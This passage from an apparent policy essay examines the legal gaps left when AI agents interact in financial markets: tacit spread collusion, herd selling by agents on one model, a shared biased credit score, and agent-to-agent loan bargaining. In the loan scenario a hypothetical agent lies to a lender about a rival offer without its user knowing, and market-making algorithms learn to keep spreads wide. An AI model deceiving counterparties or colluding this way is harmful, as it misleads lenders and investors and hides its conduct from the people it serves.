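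Both laws still concern the conduct of one person, or of people who act together. If 100 firms' systems each place genuine orders that mislead other systems only in combination, no single firm has sent a false signal. Under the EU's approach, regulators do not have to prove intent, but they must still decide whose orders had the misleading effect.

### Two market makers that keep spreads wide

Suppose two firms' market-making systems handle most of the trading in a share. Competition would bring the spread between their buying and selling prices down to 2 cents. But each system learns that when it narrows its spread, the other quickly matches it and both earn less, so they settle at 4 cents. Nobody planned this, and the systems never exchange messages. Investors pay half the spread on each share they trade, so the wider spread costs them an extra 1 cent a share, or €100,000 on a day when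 they trade 10 million shares.

Manipulation law is little help because the quotes are real and anyone can trade on them. A regulator could call the prices artificial, but would have to prove what the spread should have been.

Competition law seems a better fit, but it requires some kind of agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Firms do not break either law merely by watching and reacting to one another.

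In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on Nasdaq, a US share market, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Justice Department investigators then found recordings of traders pressing one another to keep to the convention. Two dozen firms settled with the department in 1996, and private lawsuits cost the industry about $1 billion. If two learning algorithms settled into a similar convention, there would be no such recordings for investigators to find.

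Courts look for an agreement because firms could hardly obey a ban on reacting to rivals. A petrol station owner cannot help noticing the price across the road, and a judge who found both stations' prices too high would have to set lower ones. The American lawyer Donald Turner made this argument in 1962. It is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to remove certain information from an algorithm's inputs. In the simulated market that Dou and colleagues built, hiding past prices ended the collusion that relied on punishment. But real market makers need recent prices to quote sensibly, and such an order would not stop algorithms from trading too cautiously because of a learning error.

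The two firms would face more legal risk if they used the same software vendor. When rivals knowingly give a vendor their confidential data and let its software guide their prices, a court may find that they agreed through the vendor. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, on this theory in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025.

If the firms have no such link, regulators can only try to control the spread itself. Under MiFID II, an algorithmic market maker must sign an agreement with the exchange and spend much of the day quoting within a maximum spread that the exchange sets. The exchange could lower that maximum to 3 cents, though market makers might leave if it were too low. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without finding that anyone broke the law. Unless an authority acts,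 investors will keep paying the extra €100,000 a day, with no one they can claim it from.

### Eight hundred agents that sell together

Suppose 800 retail customers each hold $25,000 of shares in one small company, and their AI agents all run on the same language model. The company reports poor results, and within two minutes every agent places an order to sell all its customer's shares. The orders total $20 million, for a stock that normally trades $5 million a day.

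Each broker must block orders that exceed its limits or look like mistakes, but an order for $25,000 does neither. The customers have no duty to test their agents, because Article 17 of MiFID II applies to investment firms and US law has no equivalent for ordinary investors. The AI Act does not class trading as high-risk. The customers have not manipulated the market, because their agents are selling for a genuine reason. If someone had published false results to make the agents sell, they would be liable in both the EU and the United States but might not have enough money to compensate everyone.

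Only the exchange has a duty that fits this case well. In the United States, the limit up-limit down rule would pause trading in the share, which gives buyers time to notice that it has become cheap. When trading resumes, though, any agent that has not yet sold will probably try again. The pause should prevent trades at a cent a share, but the price could still fall in steps to well below what the results justify. Shareholders who have to sell that day, perhaps to meet a margin call, would bear the loss.

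It is fair to ask why anyone should be responsible for this, since the law does not punish people for panicking together. In October 1987, many institutions sold futures under similar "portfolio insurance" programs, which sold more as prices fell. The authorities responded with circuit breakers rather than penalties for the sellers, and that may be the right response for agents too.

But some companies are now well placed to prevent the problem. A broker can see when its customers' agents send the same order, and the developer of a popular agent could spread those agents' sales over several hours. The developer would then have to choose which customers sell last, at the worst price, so it may prefer not to intervene unless a regulator requires it to.

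### How the AI Act treats connected systems

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model in Article 3 sufficient to cover them. Nugteren welcomes the Commission's draft rule that treats connected systems as one, but points out that the rule is limited because agents under separate control can harm people without jointly serving any purpose on the high-risk list.

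Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a part of it, covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. In July 2026, legislators added AI models to the parts covered, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 25*. A lender that builds a scoring agent on another company's model therefore needs such an agreement. Companies that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tools are general-purpose models.

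These agreements will help a lender learn about weaknesses in the model it rents. But they connect only companies in the same supply chain, so the lender learns nothing from them about a rival's system or a customer's agent. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, adds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on applying Article 25.

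Article 9 requires a provider to manage only those risks of its high-risk system that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. A provider cannot redesign other firms' systems, so much of the risk from interaction falls outside this duty.

The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to addressing interaction directly. It requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after launch and, "where relevant", analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, in the Act's preamble, extends this analysis to other devices and software, so a lender could not ignore a fixed-rule program merely because it isn't AI. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit systems begin, and could use it to explain what providers have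 to analyse. Even so, each provider will see only its own side of an interaction, and Nugteren finds no mechanism for providers to combine their findings.

Agents that learn from one another create a further problem. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, a provider must reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but not after changes the provider planned and documented in advance. A provider can plan for monthly retraining, but not for what its agent will learn from thousands of conversations with other parties' agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If regulators adopt that reading, providers will have to stop their agents from learning after launch or keep records detailed enough to trace how their behaviour changes.

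### One score at every bank

Suppose 40 banks use one vendor's credit score with the same cut-off, and the score underrates members of a small minority. Each bank approves 25 of its 50 applicants from this group, or 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. At any one bank, this gap of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error for 50 applicants is about 14 points. For the 2,000 such applicants across all 40 banks, the margin is only about 2 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

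US regulators would normally examine the smaller sample. According to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on multi-agent AI in finance, fair-lending law assesses a single institution's pattern of outcomes. Each bank would also pass the 80 per cent rule of thumb, since 50 is 83 per cent of 60, and the CFPB has dropped the effects test in any case. The vendor is usually not a creditor, so ECOA's duties generally do not apply to it. Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate, but a score can be unfair even when every entry is correct.

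The EU puts more responsibility on the vendor. As the score's provider under the AI Act, the vendor must check its data for bias from December 2027. After the SCHUFA ruling, it may also have to explain the score to applicants. This makes sense because the vendor may hold data on applicants to all 40 banks, which no single bank can see.

Neither regulatory system deals well with a creditworthy person whom an unbiased score wrongly rates as a bad risk. The vendor and all 40 banks can show acceptable error rates. Redesigning the score would not fix the problem, because the harm comes from how many banks use it, but the vendor could warn banks not to rely on the score alone. The applicant can ask for a human review at each EU bank separately. Nobody has a duty to count the creditworthy people whom all the lenders refuse.

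### A borrower's agent and a lender's agent

Suppose a woman asks her personal AI agent to get the best rate on a €10,000 loan. The agent falsely tells the lender's agent that a rival has offered 7 per cent, and the lender's agent cuts its rate from 9 to 7.5 per cent. She saves about €150 in the first year without knowing that her agent lied.

Most of the duties belong to the lender. If its agent assesses the borrower's creditworthiness, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply, and she can already ask for a human review under the Consumer Credit Directive. The borrower has no duties as a deployer of her own agent, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, according to a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The two agents are unlikely to count as one system, since they work for different parties with opposed goals.

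The company that made her agent is a provider, but bargaining over a loan is not a high-risk use. However, the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Her agent might therefore be high-risk because a bank could use it to judge borrowers. The resulting duties would do little to stop the agent from lying to banks on her behalf.

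Contract law covers much of what these rules leave out. Courts have tended to treat software as a tool of the person who uses it, so a deal made by the software would normally bind that person. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led algorithms to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer of the algorithm that profited knew or believed when writing it, and found that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. This test suits a program with fixed rules, but the developers of a language model do not write its negotiating moves, so they may have had no relevant belief.

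The lender might argue that the invented offer was a misrepresentation. If the agent had invented a higher income instead, the lender might be unable to cancel the loan, because the directive allows it to cancel only if the borrower knowingly gave false information. Lenders can protect themselves by verifying what an agent tells them.

The borrower is more exposed if her own agent makes the mistake. It might reveal that she would accept 10 per cent, and she would overpay without ever finding out. A developer that charges for helping people get loans may count as a credit intermediary, with duties under the directive, but the maker of a free general-purpose assistant probably does not. This case still leaves the smallest gap in the rules of the four cases, because it has only two sides and each could keep a record of the conversation.

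### Oversight of shared suppliers

When many firms rent the same model, supervisors can examine it in one place. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical based on how much disruption its failure would cause, which financial firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although banks can use both companies' models through listed cloud providers.

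EU overseers can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information faces daily fines of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier rejects a recommendation, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the service as a last resort.

Britain's regime for critical third parties began in January 2025. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA supervise the services those companies provide to finance. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. Under a 1962 law, US bank regulators can examine many of the companies that serve banks, but the regulators do not publish a comparable list of companies.

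These regimes are meant mainly to keep services secure and running. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that the failure of a shared model or interface could spread across the financial system, and DORA is well suited to that danger. But a supplier whose model runs without interruption could pass every resilience test even if 30 funds follow the model's advice to sell the same shares on the same morning. DORA also makes firms consider concentration before signing certain contracts, though each firm assesses only its own dependence.

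### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | Case it would help most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | A borrower's agent and a lender's agent | Less privacy, and a body to issue and revoke them |
| Disclosure of shared models | Customers' agents that sell together | Regular reporting by brokers and firms |
| Joint testing | Market makers that keep spreads wide | Access to firms' most valuable software |
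| Limits on concentration | One score at every bank | Less accurate or more expensive models |
| Incident reporting | A borrower's agent and a lender's agent | False alarms, and staff to investigate them |

Identifiers would let the lender confirm whose agent it is dealing with, and they are the basis of the "know your agent" idea that the CFTC has discussed. Nugteren wants them to be verifiable and supported by logs of interactions between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody has the authority to issue and revoke identities for every agent that might appear. A broker could do this for the agents on its own platform, so regulators could start there. Identifiers would help little with the two market makers, because the exchange already knows who they are.

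Disclosure of shared models seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. If brokers reported which model each customer's agent uses and what the agent holds, a regulator could see, for example, that agents using one model held $20 million of a share that trades $5 million a day. It could then ask brokers to stagger orders before anything went wrong. Regulators should keep the data confidential, because traders who knew what the agents held could sell before they did.

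A regulator could run both market makers' systems in one simulator, briefly narrow one system's spread and see whether the other retaliates. Firms would resist handing over their software, as they did when the CFTC wanted their source code. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that regulators run their own agents to watch the whole sector for collusive or destabilising patterns. Monitoring live trading requires less access to firms' secrets than simulation, but regulators can easily mistake ordinary caution for collusion.

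Limits on concentration are the only remedy in the table that would directly help people who are refused everywhere because banks use the same score. Suppose every bank uses the vendor's score and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. Regulators then make half the banks switch to a rival score that leads them to wrongly refuse 12 per cent. The average bank's error rate rises to 11 per cent, but if the two scores' mistakes are independent, the share of creditworthy people refused by every bank falls from 10 to 1.2 per cent. Real scores make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. At a workshop reported on by OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, participants generally agreed that the market should drive firms' choice of supplier. The write-up adds that requiring diversification is not a simple fix because so few suppliers are available.

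The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It defines "serious incident" but not "incident", as the European Commission (2025) acknowledges in draft guidance. According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft generally treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. If 40 banks use a score that works as its vendor intended, none of them has an obvious incident to report.

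Reports would also go to different places. Nugteren explains that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and that outsiders have no formal way to report. Letting consumer groups and researchers submit reports would cost little. A debt charity might well notice before any bank does that the same kind of client is being refused credit everywhere.

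### The case for waiting

Researchers have not yet documented AI agents from different firms jointly causing serious harm in a live market. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Circuit breakers already limit the damage from a sudden crash. Regulators could also interpret existing duties, such as the ban on contributing to a disorderly market, more broadly.

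Regulating early could also make things worse. A joint test of this year's models may reveal little about next year's. Expensive duties would favour the largest suppliers, which can spread the cost over many customers. Rules meant to reduce dependence on a few models could therefore increase it. The EU has already had to delay its rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards were late, and standards for interacting agents are at a much earlier stage.

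These are good reasons to hold off on concentration limits and compulsory joint testing, but weaker reasons not to collect data. Retail customers have adopted trading agents faster than professional firms have, and a regulator that starts asking about models only after a crash will have no earlier figures for comparison. Breeden argued that the question is becoming whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses them well. Without data collection, regulators will also miss borrowers whom every bank wrongly refuses, because those refusals, unlike a crash, do not show up in prices.
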